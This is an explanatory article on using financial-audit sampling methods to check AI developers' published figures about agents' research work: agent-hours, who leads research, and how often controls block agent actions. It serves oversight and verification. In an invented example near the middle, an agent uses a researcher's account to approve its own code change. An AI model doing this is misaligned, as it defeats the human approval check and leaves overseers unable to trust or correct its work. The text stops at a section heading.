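# Audit sampling applied to logs of AI agents' research work

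## What do AI developers report about AI agents' research work, and why would an auditor sample the logs?

Audit sampling means checking some of a set of records to draw a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors work this way because a large company records more transactions in a year than any team could examine. AI developers now also have too many records to read in full. Their researchers hand much of the daily work of building new models to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running code, searching files and starting other programs. Software records what each agent does in an agent log. In September 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published figures on how much of their own research such agents do. An auditor, meaning here an outside party that checks a developer's figures and states a conclusion about them, would have to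 sample the logs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. The paper's best-known figure is that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

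"Leads" is a grade on a scale. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explained that the worry is a shift from a stage where AI "collaborates" with people to one where it leads, by making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. So the 26% measures something different from the share of code AI writes. The Decoder reported Anthropic's statement that Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code. The two figures are compatible because a researcher can decide what to build and have an agent write nearly all the code.

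To produce the 26% figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, grouped them into 542 nodes (378 of them at the finest level of detail), and had Claude do the rating. The sample is large enough that, if Anthropic drew the tasks purely at random and counted each one separately, chance would rarely move a 26% share by more than 0.7 of a percentage point. An auditor should worry more about whether the July records held all the work, whether the grouping put unlike tasks together (the finest nodes would hold about 40 tasks each on average), and whether a person who read the same task would agree with Claude about who led it.

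Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions for August 2026 and reported that about 1 in 47,000 was blocked, or at least 21,000 in the month. The rate could be low because agents seldom tried anything out of bounds, or because they tried often and the controls missed most of it. To find out which, somebody has to look at decisions that were not blocked.

The remaining measurement is how compute is divided among uses. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". There is good reason to agree, because chips, electricity and cloud contracts leave evidence outside the agent log that an auditor can compare with the log.

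OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days earlier, reports that as of mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, with a workday set at eight hours. That is 24.8 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human labour, so the ratio more than tripled over the summer. The ratio measures effort and gives little information about results, because an agent that runs for nine hours and fails adds more to the total than one that succeeds in ten minutes.

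Usage is also uneven. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A small number of people therefore account for much of the total, which matters a lot when an auditor decides which entries to open.

OpenAI then sorted its agents' tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, by kind of research. It used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of output. That fraction may understate the role of planning, because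 tokens measure length and a decision to abandon a line of research can be very short.

OpenAI reported that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, though people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. These rates come from an "agentic classifier", an AI model that works through the logs as an agent would and assigns items to categories. OpenAI excluded tasks whose true outcome remained uncertain, which can distort the success rate. Suppose a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks includes 600 clear successes, 200 clear failures and 200 uncertain cases. Leaving out the uncertain cases gives a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

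OpenAI also cautions more generally that its measures of agent use cover "most, but not all" usage, because researchers' tools change so quickly. If the logs captured 90% of agent-hours (again an invented number), the true ratio would be about 3.4 agent-workdays rather than 3.1. Missing records lower a total, but they can raise or lower a percentage, depending on what sort of work is missing.

Both companies had earlier work to draw on. In March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments, such as testing whether a company's oversight would catch an agent told to sabotage its work. Two come from staff surveys. Three are operational: how researchers spend their time, what proportion of AI-generated work has defects at each level of oversight, and how many times AI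 systems tried to subvert real research. The last four are organisational, and include the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than people. Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best together because none tracks automation perfectly. They expect some to be too sensitive to publish, and suggest that companies could share those with a limited group, such as third-party auditors or government officials.

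### Why the figures need checking

OpenAI treats its disclosure as voluntary. It argued that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and promised to remain transparent "even without such a requirement". A company that reports voluntarily can choose which month to report, what to measure and how to measure it. Anthropic's 26% is based on grading who leads the work, while OpenAI's 3.1 is based on counting hours, so the two figures cannot be compared.

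People have begun to use such figures in arguments about business and policy. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 ratio in *The work now within reach*, an essay about the growth of its business, where a high figure is good news. Under some policy proposals, a high figure could be a disadvantage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has proposed thresholds for automated AI research; exceeding them would trigger incentives to move resources into other activities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a related idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: developers would adopt common limits based on measurements of their models, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A developer may therefore have reason to show customers a large figure and a regulator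 a small one, so an outsider should test the figure even if nobody suspects bad faith.

Some outside checking has begun. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) observed that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor metrics like the ones it published.

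### Totals, classifications and control rates

The published figures fall into three kinds. An error takes a different form in each, so an auditor's next step depends on the kind of figure.

| Kind of figure | Published examples | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Total | OpenAI's agent-workdays; Anthropic's split of compute | An entry records the wrong number of hours or chips, or the same hours appear twice |
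| Classification | Anthropic's 26%; OpenAI's tokens by kind of research; OpenAI's success rates | A session sits in the wrong category |
| Control rate | Anthropic's 1 blocked decision in 47,000 | The control let through something it should have stopped, or stopped something harmless |

A computer can add up the whole log, so an auditor doesn't need a sample to check the totals. Sometimes an outsider can test the arithmetic from the published numbers alone. OpenAI reported that in the week after it placed new security restrictions on its Astra model, the computing allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and offset about 85% of the decline. For all three numbers to hold, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times Astra's allocation, and the overall total must have fallen by roughly 2%, which agrees with OpenAI's description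 of the total as largely unchanged. But the numbers could be just as consistent if the underlying record of who used which chips were wrong. To find that out, the auditor has to open individual entries and compare them with other evidence.

Classifying items requires a judgement about each one, and so a rule for making that judgement. Control rates are harder still to establish, because someone has to compare what the control did with what it should have done. Software automatically records what the control did, but a reader has to decide whether that was the right action.

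### What an agent log holds

The natural place to start reading the logs is a session, which is one continuous run of an agent on a request, including any subagents (other agents it starts to handle parts of the job). Here is an invented example of a session's log.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Session and start | R-20418, 14 August, 09:12 |
| Account | A researcher on a training team |
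| Request | Find out why last night's training run went unstable, and fix the cause |
| Tool calls | 63, including reading files, running tests and launching a short training job |
| Subagents | Two, which ran for 50 and 40 minutes |
| Control decisions | 62 calls allowed, 1 blocked (an attempt to write to shared storage) |
| Output | A code change of 38 lines and a written summary |
| Time | Main agent 3 hours 10 minutes, of which 2 hours waiting for the training job |
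| Tokens | 410,000 |
| Category | "Build" (a classifier's label, added later) |

Even in this small case, "agent time" can reasonably be counted in more than one way. The main agent's and subagents' time adds up to 4 hours 40 minutes, or 0.58 of an eight-hour workday. Excluding the two hours in which the main agent only waited reduces the figure to 0.33. An auditor checking a total has to know which definition the developer used and whether it used the same one throughout.

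The category is no easier to assign. The agent diagnosed a fault, ran a job and changed some code, so any of "analyse", "run" and "build" could apply. The control blocked 1 of 63 calls, or about 1.6%, but the log covers only one session, so the result could equally be reported as blocked calls in 100% of sessions.

Software records the times, token counts, account and tool calls in each entry as they happen, while the category is a judgment made later by a classifier. Anthropic used both kinds of data in a study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A model read the transcripts and classified the sessions, and Anthropic then checked the results against telemetry, the counts that software collects automatically. The sessions came from outside users rather than Anthropic's own researchers, but an auditor of research logs can make the same check. For example, if a classifier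 files a session under "no code written" and the telemetry shows a change of 38 lines, one of the two is wrong.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs and other intermediate outputs, which makes their work "more transparent and auditable than equivalent human work". This seems right about what the agent did, but less clearly right about who led the work. The researcher in the example may have already guessed the cause and told the agent where to look, or she may have had no idea. The request reads the same in both cases, so an auditor who wants to know will have to ask her.

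### From a sample to a conclusion

A person who spent ten seconds on each agent decision would need about 1,400 working years to read a billion of them. An AI model could read them much faster, but the auditor would then be relying on the model's readings and would need to check a sample of those.

Before drawing a sample, an auditor must define the population, the sampling frame and the sampling unit. The population is all the items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every agent session that contributed to a developer's research in July. The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. If some researchers used a new tool that the logging system did not yet cover, those sessions belong to the population but are missing from the frame, so no sample from the frame can provide information about them. In its caveat about coverage, OpenAI admits that its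 frame and population differ. The sampling unit is what counts as one item, such as an action, a session, a task, a token or an hour. Anthropic's exercise used the task as its unit.

In a random sample, chance decides which items the auditor sees, and every item in the frame has a known, nonzero probability of selection. In the simplest version, that probability is the same for every item. In a hand-picked sample, a person chooses the items. In another invented example, a log holds 10,000 sessions, and 500 of them (5%) are deviations, meaning items that fail the auditor's test, here because they are in the wrong category. A random sample of 100 sessions will contain five deviations on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.6%. If the developer picks the 100 sessions, it can easily pick 100 clean ones, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing sessions that are short and easy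 to explain. If a suspicious auditor picks them by looking for odd labels, 40 might be deviations. Neither 0% nor 40% is a valid estimate of the deviation rate in the whole log.

Hand-picking sessions is still useful for finding out how things go wrong. An auditor with that aim should look where trouble seems likely, and the 40 bad sessions would be very instructive, but their results can't be projected onto the other 9,900. Many auditors use both hand-picked and random samples and keep the results separate. The auditor should draw the random sample, and only after the developer has handed over a fixed copy of the log, so that nobody can alter the chosen sessions beforehand.

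Sampling risk is the risk that a sample, even a random one, leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item in the same way would. The auditor may accept a figure that is badly wrong or reject one that is fine. Random selection lets the auditor calculate this risk, which is usually expressed through a confidence level, and reduce it by drawing more items. Suppose an auditor reports, at 95% confidence, that no more than a certain percentage of sessions are deviations. The 95% means that if the auditor repeatedly drew samples from the same log and calculated a limit from each, at least 95% of those limits would equal or exceed the true rate. It does not mean that the developer's figure is 95% likely to be correct.

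Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling, such as a reader misunderstanding a session, a vague rule for sorting sessions, or an incomplete log. Checking more sessions fixes none of these. An auditor who checked all 10,000 sessions would have no sampling risk left but would still have the same trouble with a vague rule. Anthropic's large sample of 15,000 tasks therefore settles little about the 26%, because it addresses only sampling risk, which was the smaller problem.

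An auditor's conclusion usually gives one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor gathers more evidence and concludes that the figure is properly stated in every respect that matters. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing came to light to suggest the figure is wrong. Neither level is a percentage. Testing a sample at 95% confidence does not give 95% assurance, because the auditor must also account for non-sampling risks.

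Both kinds also require criteria, which are fixed rules for how the developer should have arrived at the figure. Agent-workdays could meet this condition fairly easily once the developer had written down how to treat waiting time and subagents. "Leads" is harder, because the auditor would need a rule clear enough that two people reading the same task would usually give it the same grade. Without such a rule, the auditor could still reach the narrower conclusion that Anthropic followed the procedure it described, meaning that it drew the tasks from the July records and grouped them as stated, and correctly added up the ratings that Claude gave. The auditor would have to word the report so that nobody could mistake this for confirmation that Claude leads about a quarter of the research.

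## How many log entries must be checked to bound an error rate?

Once an auditor has a rule for telling a right log entry from a wrong one, the number of entries to check depends mainly on how low an error rate the auditor wants to establish, and almost not at all on the length of the log. If 59 randomly chosen entries are all correct, the auditor can conclude at 95% confidence that at most 5% of the log's entries are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires checking 2,995 entries, again with no errors.

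These numbers come from attribute sampling, in which each item passes or fails a test and the auditor draws a conclusion about the failure rate. Financial auditors mostly use it to test controls, the procedures a company follows to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a manager's signature before a payment. The usual handbook is *Audit Sampling* (1992), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Graham's *Audit Sampling* (2019) is the edition now on sale.

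Attribute sampling gives every deviation the same weight, so a misfiled ten-second session counts as much as a misfiled ten-hour one. This works well for checking classifications and measuring how often controls fail, but poorly for testing a total.

### The steps

1. Define the deviation, meaning exactly what makes an item fail.
2. Set the tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate the auditor could accept and still rely on the records.
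3. Estimate the expected deviation rate, usually from an earlier audit or a few trial items.
4. Choose the acceptable risk of concluding that the true rate is within the tolerable rate when it is actually higher. A 5% risk corresponds to 95% confidence.
5. Find the sample size that fits those three numbers.
6. Select that many items at random and test each one.
7. Compute the upper deviation limit, the highest rate consistent with the sample at the chosen confidence. If it does not exceed the tolerable rate, the sample supports relying on the records.

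The first four steps call for judgement. After that the auditor needs only arithmetic and patience.

### When every item is clean

The simplest case is a sample with no deviations. Call the tolerable rate t and the acceptable risk r, and suppose the true rate in the log is exactly t. A randomly chosen entry is then clean with probability 1 − t, and n entries are all clean with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. The auditor wants a log this bad to produce a clean sample no more often than the acceptable risk allows:

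(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ r

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − t) is negative, so that dividing by it reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(r) / ln(1 − t)

With a tolerable rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, the required sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513, or about 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. A log with a deviation rate above 5% is even less likely to produce a sample with no deviations, so 59 entries are enough for those logs too.

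| Tolerable rate | Items at 90% confidence | Items at 95% confidence | Items at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the tolerable error rate t is small, an auditor working at 95% confidence needs roughly 3/t clean items, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − t) is about −t. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases that number by only about half, but cutting the tolerable rate by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

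Even regulators sometimes treat the 95% as the probability that the records are right. In 2023, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed the sampling methods of seven large firms. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* describes a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the balance under test is free of material misstatement. To calculate such a probability, the auditor would also need to know how common bad logs are. If, for example, nine logs in ten had a deviation rate of exactly 5% and the tenth had none, then after 59 clean items there would still be about a 30% chance that the log was one of the bad ones.

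### When some items fail

Most real samples contain a deviation or two. The auditor then looks for the rate at which a result this good, or better, would occur only as often as the acceptable risk allows. If k of the n items are deviations, the upper deviation limit u is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = r, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The left-hand side is the binomial probability of finding k deviations or fewer. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean sample.

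Auditors usually look the answer up in tables of upper limits. The AICPA publishes these tables, and a McGraw Hill textbook reprints a version for larger samples. These are some of the values at 95% confidence.

| Sample size | None found | One found | Two found | Three found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
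| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The tables err on the side of caution. Solving the equation for two deviations in 200 gives 3.11%, which appears as 3.2%.

The best estimate of the true rate is still the rate in the sample, which is 1% for two deviations in 200. The upper limit of 3.2% is 2.2 percentage points higher to allow for the chance that the sample happened to include unusually few deviations. An auditor should publish both numbers, since a developer could correctly quote the 1% and a critic the 3.2% from the same sample.

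### Relying too much and relying too little

The formulas above limit what auditors call the risk of overreliance, the chance of accepting a log whose true error rate exceeds the tolerable rate. The risk of underreliance is the chance of rejecting a log whose true error rate is tolerable.

The 59-item test limits the risk of accepting a log with too many deviations (overreliance), but it does little to limit the risk of rejecting an acceptable one (underreliance). Suppose 1% of a log's entries are deviations, well within a tolerable rate of 5%. A sample of 59 will contain at least one deviation about 45% of the time, and a single deviation is enough to push the upper limit past 5% and fail the log.

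The remedy is to plan for some deviations, by setting an expected deviation rate above zero, and draw a larger sample. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk of overreliance, the AICPA gives the sample sizes below. The last column, calculated from the binomial formula, is the chance of wrongly failing a log whose true deviation rate is 1%.

| Expected rate | Sample size | Deviations allowed | Chance of failing a log with a 1% rate |
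|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 0 | 45% |
| 1% | 93 | 1 | 24% |
| 1.5% | 124 | 2 | 13% |
| 2% | 181 | 4 | 4% |

As the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate, the auditor has to distinguish between two close numbers, so the sample grows quickly. It reaches 234 at an expected rate of 2.5% and 361 at 3%. AICPA includes these two sizes only as illustrations and does not suggest that such a test would be cost-effective. If the auditor expects a rate above the tolerable one, running the test is pointless.

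Financial auditors worry much more about overreliance on a control than about wrongly distrusting one. After the second mistake, they do more work elsewhere and usually still reach the right opinion. But if an outside auditor wrongly rejects an AI developer's published figure, there may be no further work to correct the mistake, and the public finding would do real damage, including making other developers less willing to let auditors in. An auditor of agent logs therefore has good reason to check the larger sample.

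### Why the length of the log hardly matters

The formulas so far treat every draw as if it came from the same unchanging log. In practice an auditor doesn't check the same entry twice, so each clean entry leaves a slightly higher share of deviations among those that remain. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution. If a log has N entries and D of them are deviations, the probability that n random entries are all clean is

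(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

In a log of 10,000 entries with 500 deviations, the first factor is 0.9500 and the 59th is 0.9497. The product of all 59 factors is 4.81%, compared with 4.85% from the simpler formula. In a log of a billion entries, the factors barely change. The table shows how many clean entries an auditor would need from each log at 95% confidence.

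| Tolerable rate | Log of 10,000 entries | Log of a billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 294 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,588 | 2,995 |

The correction is noticeable only in the bottom row, where the auditor would read about a quarter of the smaller log. AICPA advises treating any population above 5,000 items as infinite. That works for the tolerable rates used in financial audits, but an auditor who wants a very low limit on the error rate in a modest-sized log can save some effort by using the exact formula.

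An auditor can test a log of a billion agent decisions by checking the same few hundred or few thousand entries that a much smaller log would need. But the sample only limits the error rate, and even a low rate can mean many errors in a large log. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions for August. If a sample established a limit of 0.1%, a million of those decisions could still be bad, and the sample would very probably miss an event that happened only a handful of times.

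The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws entries individually and at random. Entries from the same session or day tend to resemble each other, so 59 entries taken as whole sessions or days contain less information than 59 drawn separately.

### What the standards require

Auditing standards leave nearly all of these choices to the auditor. In the United States, *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers sampling in audits of companies with publicly traded shares, and the AICPA's AU-C 530 covers it in other audits. Many other countries use the international standard, ISA 530, whose British version is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). All of these standards are for financial audits, so applying them to an AI developer's research figures would be voluntary.

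The British version requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection and that the sample be large enough to reduce sampling risk to "an acceptably low level", but it sets no number for either the level or the sample size. PCAOB gives illustrative figures. It suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests will contribute. In its example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample has 60 items. The sampling risk may be acceptably low if the sample contains no deviations, and unacceptably high if it contains two or more. PCAOB does not discuss exactly one deviation, but the AICPA table gives an upper limit of 7.7% for that case at 95% confidence, which exceeds the tolerable rate.

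Statistical sampling is optional under all three standards. To count as statistical under ISA 530, a method must select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the results. Any other method is non-statistical, however many items the auditor checks. According to AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1983), auditors were using selected tests early in the twentieth century, but a committee of the institute did not conclude until 1962 that its standards permitted statistical sampling. O'Reilly's *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling*, a summary for practitioners, confirms that either approach can provide sufficient evidence under AU-C 530.

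The PCAOB expects a proper non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. It lets auditors choose between the two because statistical sampling brings the costs of training staff, designing each sample and selecting the items. Those costs were a reasonable objection when the records were paper vouchers in filing cabinets. Agent logs are electronic and their entries can carry serial numbers, so drawing a random sample takes almost no work. Without a random sample, readers of a public report would have to trust the auditor's assessment of the sampling risk.

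### What large audit firms do

The samples that large firms use to test controls are small. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the Big Four and two other international firms. The six split evenly between statistical and non-statistical methods for testing controls. Five of them gave numbers:

- Four used a confidence level of 90%, or between 90% and 95%. The fifth went as low as 60% for some audits.
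- All planned for no deviations, though one sometimes allowed for one.
- Two set the tolerable rate at 10%. The other three used ranges that started at 5% or 6% and ended at 9.5% or 10%.

Christensen and colleagues calculated that the inputs with confidence levels of 90% or more would require samples of 22 to 59 items. At 60% confidence and a tolerable error rate of 10%, nine items with no errors would be enough.

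The later British review, by the FRC, found much the same. For a control that operates many times a day, firms planning for no deviations sampled between 10 and 60 items, although they rarely used the extremes. If a sample of 10 has no deviations, the upper limit on the deviation rate is still about 21%, even at 90% confidence. Two firms let their teams plan for one deviation, which raised the sample from 25 to 40. The larger sample keeps the upper limit similar. In the AICPA tables, the limit at 90% confidence is 8.8% for 25 items with no deviations and 9.4% for 40 items with one. One of the seven firms did not use a statistical model to set its sample sizes, and some of the others struggled at first to explain how theirs had been derived from one.

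Firms also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system while trying not to favour some over others. Five of the six firms in the American survey permitted it, and only one of them required teams to check more items when they used it. The survey relied on head offices' descriptions of their policies. The FRC also looked at working papers, and found several cases in which the team had recorded a haphazard selection as random.

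The firms disagree about what to do when a sample contains a deviation. Two told Christensen and colleagues that a team could double the sample and still accept the control if it found no more deviations. This affects the risk, because the auditor has already seen the first result. Another firm said it usually didn't enlarge the sample, since a larger one would probably contain more deviations.

These small samples are defensible when a test of controls is only one part of the evidence. As PCAOB points out, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, and the auditor will normally test the amounts as well. But if a developer states that people approved its agents' changes, the approvals are all there is to test, and no later test of amounts will make up for a weak sample. An auditor who checked only the firms' usual 25 items could rule out little more than a high rate of unapproved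 changes.

### An example: did a person approve every change?

Suppose a developer reports that in August a person approved every change its agents made to its training code before the change took effect. This example and its results are invented.

The auditor begins by defining a deviation. AICPA advises tying the definition to the company's established procedure. For example, the auditor should use "a paid invoice that has not been stamped 'Paid'" rather than a vague phrase about ineffective cancellation of documents. For logs of an AI agent's work, a deviation could be a change that took effect before a person had approved its final version. This definition would not count a careless approval as a deviation. If the developer wanted to claim that reviews were careful, it would have to make that claim separately and define careful review.

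The population is the 48,000 agent changes that the code repository lists as having taken effect in August. The auditor samples from the repository rather than from the list of approvals because a change that nobody approved isn't on that list. In AICPA's equivalent example, an auditor testing whether a company bills for everything it ships has to start from the shipments, because an unbilled shipment doesn't appear among the bills. Whether the repository's list is complete is a separate question. The sampling unit is the single change, even though one session may produce several, because the developer's rule requires an approval for each change.

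Some of the work needs no sample. A script can look for an approval entry beside each of the 48,000 changes, and AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) explains that applying a test to every item by computer isn't sampling. But even if the script finds an entry for every change, it can't establish whether a person recorded each approval, since an agent with access to a researcher's account could have done so itself. Finding out requires comparing sign-in records and messages, and sometimes asking the researcher, which is far too slow to do 48,000 times.

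A single test may be enough for the software that blocks changes without an approval entry, if the company has good controls over alterations to that software. The AICPA allows something like this for automated controls, since a program treats every transaction alike unless somebody alters it. But testing the software doesn't show who made an approval entry, and the same reasoning doesn't extend to the agents, which may behave differently from one change to the next.

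The auditor chooses a tolerable rate of 1% and a 5% risk of overreliance, and expects about one change in a thousand to fail because of some mistake. A sample of 299 with no failures would meet the target, but at the expected rate the auditor would reject an acceptable log about 26% of the time. The auditor therefore chooses a sample of 473, which allows one failure and reduces the chance of rejecting an acceptable log to about 8%.

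A computer numbers the changes and picks 473 at random, with a few spares. Taking every hundredth change from a random starting point would be simpler, but it can give an unrepresentative sample if the log has a repeating pattern. The AICPA describes a payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. Selecting every tenth name produces either only crew leaders or no crew leaders. An agent that runs on a fixed schedule could create a similar pattern in a log.

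Four of the selected changes are edits to documentation, which the claim doesn't cover, so the auditor replaces them with the first four spares. The auditor confirms that a person approved 470 of the final 473 changes. In one of the other three, an agent used a researcher's account to approve its own change. In the remaining two, the developer has deleted the sign-in records, as it does after a month, and neither researcher can remember the change.

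Under both PCAOB and FRC rules, items like the last two normally count as deviations if the auditor can't test them and no suitable alternative is available. Without such a rule, a company could improve its results by losing records. With both items counted, the sample has three deviations and an upper limit of 1.6%, which is above the tolerable 1%, so the developer fails the test. If the developer had kept its sign-in records longer and they had shown a person's approval, there would have been only one deviation and an upper limit just under 1%.

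The auditor also has to investigate the cause of each deviation. If the agent that approved its own change used a password stored in a shared file, the auditor can list and check every change approved from that account, as the FRC suggests when deviations have a common feature. Under ISA 530, the auditor can treat a deviation as an anomaly only if there is a high degree of certainty that nothing similar affects the rest of the population, and the FRC expects anomalies to be extremely rare.

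One confirmed deviation makes the developer's claim of "every" false. A clean sample couldn't have proved it true either, since even with 2,995 clean items, 48 of the 48,000 changes could still have been unapproved. The auditor can report a best estimate that 0.6% of changes, or about 300, lack a verifiable human approval, and that at 95% confidence the figure is no higher than 1.6%, or about 780. The developer could fairly replace "every" with "at least 98%".

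## How can a sample test a reported total, such as agent-hours or compute?

To test a total, an auditor can sample hours instead of sessions. If a developer reports 12 million agent-hours, the auditor picks 60 of those hours at random, finds the session each belongs to, and works out how much of that session's recorded time is correct. Long sessions contain more hours, so they are more likely to be checked, which is useful because a mistake in a long session can distort the total more.

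In monetary-unit sampling, auditors give every dollar in a total, such as the sum of customers' debts, the same chance of selection. AICPA suggests picturing each dollar as a hook that snags the whole balance it belongs to. In an agent log, the unit can be an hour, a token or a GPU-hour (one graphics chip running for one hour). When sampling by time, a ten-hour session has 3,600 times the chance of selection of a ten-second one. When usage is as uneven as OpenAI's, a simple random sample of sessions would mostly contain small ones.

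The method dates from the late 1950s, when Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began looking for a way to use statistics in the firm's audits. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review by a panel of the US National Research Council, explains that the usual survey formulas were unsuitable because most accounting records are right, so a sample often contains no errors. The formulas then give an estimated error of zero with a margin of zero, as if the auditor had checked every record. With Frederick Stephan of Princeton University, Stringer worked out a procedure that gives a sensible limit on the error even when the sample contains none, and presented it to statisticians in 1963. Anderson and Teitlebaum wrote about sampling by the dollar in 1973.

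### An example with 12 million agent-hours

In this invented example, a developer reports 12 million agent-hours for a quarter, spread over 3.7 million sessions. The auditor sets the tolerable misstatement, the largest acceptable error in the total, at 600,000 hours, or 5%. The auditor wants 95% confidence that the total is not overstated by more than that.

The first thing to calculate is the interval, the number of hours between one selection and the next. AICPA's rule is to divide the tolerable misstatement by a reliability factor, which is 3.0 for a 5% risk when the auditor expects no errors:

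600,000 / 3.0 = 200,000 hours

12,000,000 / 200,000 = 60 selections

The 3.0 is the same 3 as in the 3/t rule for clean samples, with hours in place of log entries.

Next, a computer lists every session with a running total of hours. The last total should be 12 million. If it isn't, the auditor has found an error before opening any sessions. The auditor then picks a random starting point between 1 and 200,000, here 137,402, and selects the session that contains that hour. The next selections are the sessions containing hours 337,402 and 537,402, and so on up to 11,937,402. This is the part of the list around the first selection.

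| Session | Recorded hours | Running total | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-041877 | 2.1 | 137,396.4 | No |
| R-041878 | 11.3 | 137,407.7 | Yes, it contains hour 137,402 |
| R-041879 | 0.4 | 137,408.1 | No |

Session R-041878 had an 11.3 in 200,000 chance of selection, or about 1 in 17,700. Any session at least as large as the interval is certain to be selected. This would include a session whose 10,000 subagents each ran for a day. The auditor would add any error in that session to the result without scaling it up, because no sampling was involved.

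The auditor now compares the recorded time of each selected session with other evidence. The recorded time is right in 58 of the 60 sessions. One session has 5 recorded hours, but the agent spent 2 of them waiting for a training job, which the developer's rules exclude. The taint, meaning the error divided by the recorded size, is 2/5 = 0.40. The other has 30 recorded hours instead of 27 because the software counted a subagent's 3 hours twice, so its taint is 3/30 = 0.10.

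Each selection stands for 200,000 hours. The auditor therefore projects the two taints to the whole log as follows:

0.40 × 200,000 + 0.10 × 200,000 = 100,000 hours

The five hours of actual error project to an overstatement of 100,000 hours, which is the best estimate of the error in the total. The auditor still has to allow for sampling risk, usually with the Stringer bound. This upper limit on the overstatement starts from the limit for a clean sample and adds an amount for each error found. AICPA's reliability factor for a 5% risk is 3.00 with no errors, 4.75 with one and 6.30 with two, so the first error adds 1.75 and the second 1.55. The auditor multiplies each increase by that error's taint, starting with the largest taint.

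| Part of the limit | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic allowance, needed even for a clean sample | 3.00 × 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Taint of 0.40 | 1.75 × 0.40 × 200,000 | 140,000 |
| Taint of 0.10 | 1.55 × 0.10 × 200,000 | 31,000 |
| Stringer bound | | 771,000 |

The limit is above 600,000, so the auditor cannot accept the total. But the best estimate is an overstatement of only 0.8%, so this result does not prove that the developer's figure is badly wrong. The plan was too tight because the basic allowance used up the whole tolerance, so even one slightly overstated session was enough to fail the total.

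To plan for 100,000 hours of error, an auditor using the AICPA's method would have multiplied that figure by 1.6, subtracted the result from the tolerable misstatement, and divided the remainder by 3.0. This would have given a sampling interval of about 146,700 hours and 82 selections. With the same two taints, the limit would have been about 565,000 hours, and the total would have passed.

Even with the smaller sample, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the total is overstated by no more than 771,000 hours, so the true figure is at least 11.2 million. This minimum holds even if some other sessions are understated.

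### Is the Stringer bound too high?

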